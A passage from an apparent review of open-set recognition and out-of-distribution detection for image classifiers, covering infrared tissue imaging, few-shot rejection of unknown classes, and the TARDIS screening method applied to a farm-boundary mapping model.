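But Oh and colleagues tested only known classes, so their results are only indirect evidence about rejection. They tested 11 uncertainty scores, including nearest neighbour and ViM, by discarding the most uncertain images and checking how well the classifier's confidence matched its accuracy on the rest. The infrared network did worse with all 11. An unknown with an unusual spectrum might even be easy to detect. The networks were also trained on this one task with full training sets, while a few-shot classifier usually uses an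 encoder trained on other data. An encoder trained on photographs would have learned about edges and textures, but these may not carry over to infrared images.

Standard methods for making networks more robust helped only a little. The best one, which retrains with extra weight on the images a first network misclassified, raised accuracy from 76.4% to 80.4%. Combining the infrared images with the imitation stained slides reached 84.7%, but training the network that makes the imitations requires pairs of infrared and stained images.

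### Using these remedies with few labels

Most of these remedies depend on statistics that a small support set can't provide. For tissue, CLASP describes each image with 62 numbers, and its accuracy depends on knowing the correlations between them. When Islam and colleagues ignored these correlations, AUROC on the tissue slides fell from 87.5% to 80.2%. PRISM needs 512 directions, but 25 labelled images can supply at most 24.

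Unlabelled images could help, but CLASP and similar methods need images that contain only known classes. A hospital may be able to collect scans that its doctors have already judged healthy, but a biologist with a fresh plankton sample would first have to remove the unknown species, which is the task the classifier was meant to perform.

FOSSeL's encoder training is less demanding because the unlabelled data can include unknowns. It took about 33 hours per scene on a single graphics card, which many laboratories can manage. Of the remedies tried on these data, it looks the most practical for someone with a large archive of raw images and few labels. However, Pereira and colleagues tested it only within single scenes, so its value for images from a new season or instrument is unknown. It also doesn't solve the problem of setting the threshold.

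Ekim and colleagues came closest to a real-world test when they used TARDIS with a model that draws farm field boundaries. They compared 500 of the model's training images with 1,200 satellite images from random land locations worldwide. TARDIS mostly flagged deserts and icy regions, including the Sahara, inner Australia and Icelandic glaciers. They estimate that TARDIS could screen mainland Africa in under four hours on one graphics card.

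In a separate check on countries with reference maps, the model tended to do worse where TARDIS's scores were less clear-cut, as in Portugal, Cambodia and Vietnam, which suggests that the scores carry some information about errors. But the researchers had no reference maps for the 1,200 images, so they couldn't measure whether the model made more mistakes in the flagged places. A desert is unfamiliar to a model trained on farmland, but the model may still map it correctly because there are no fields to find.
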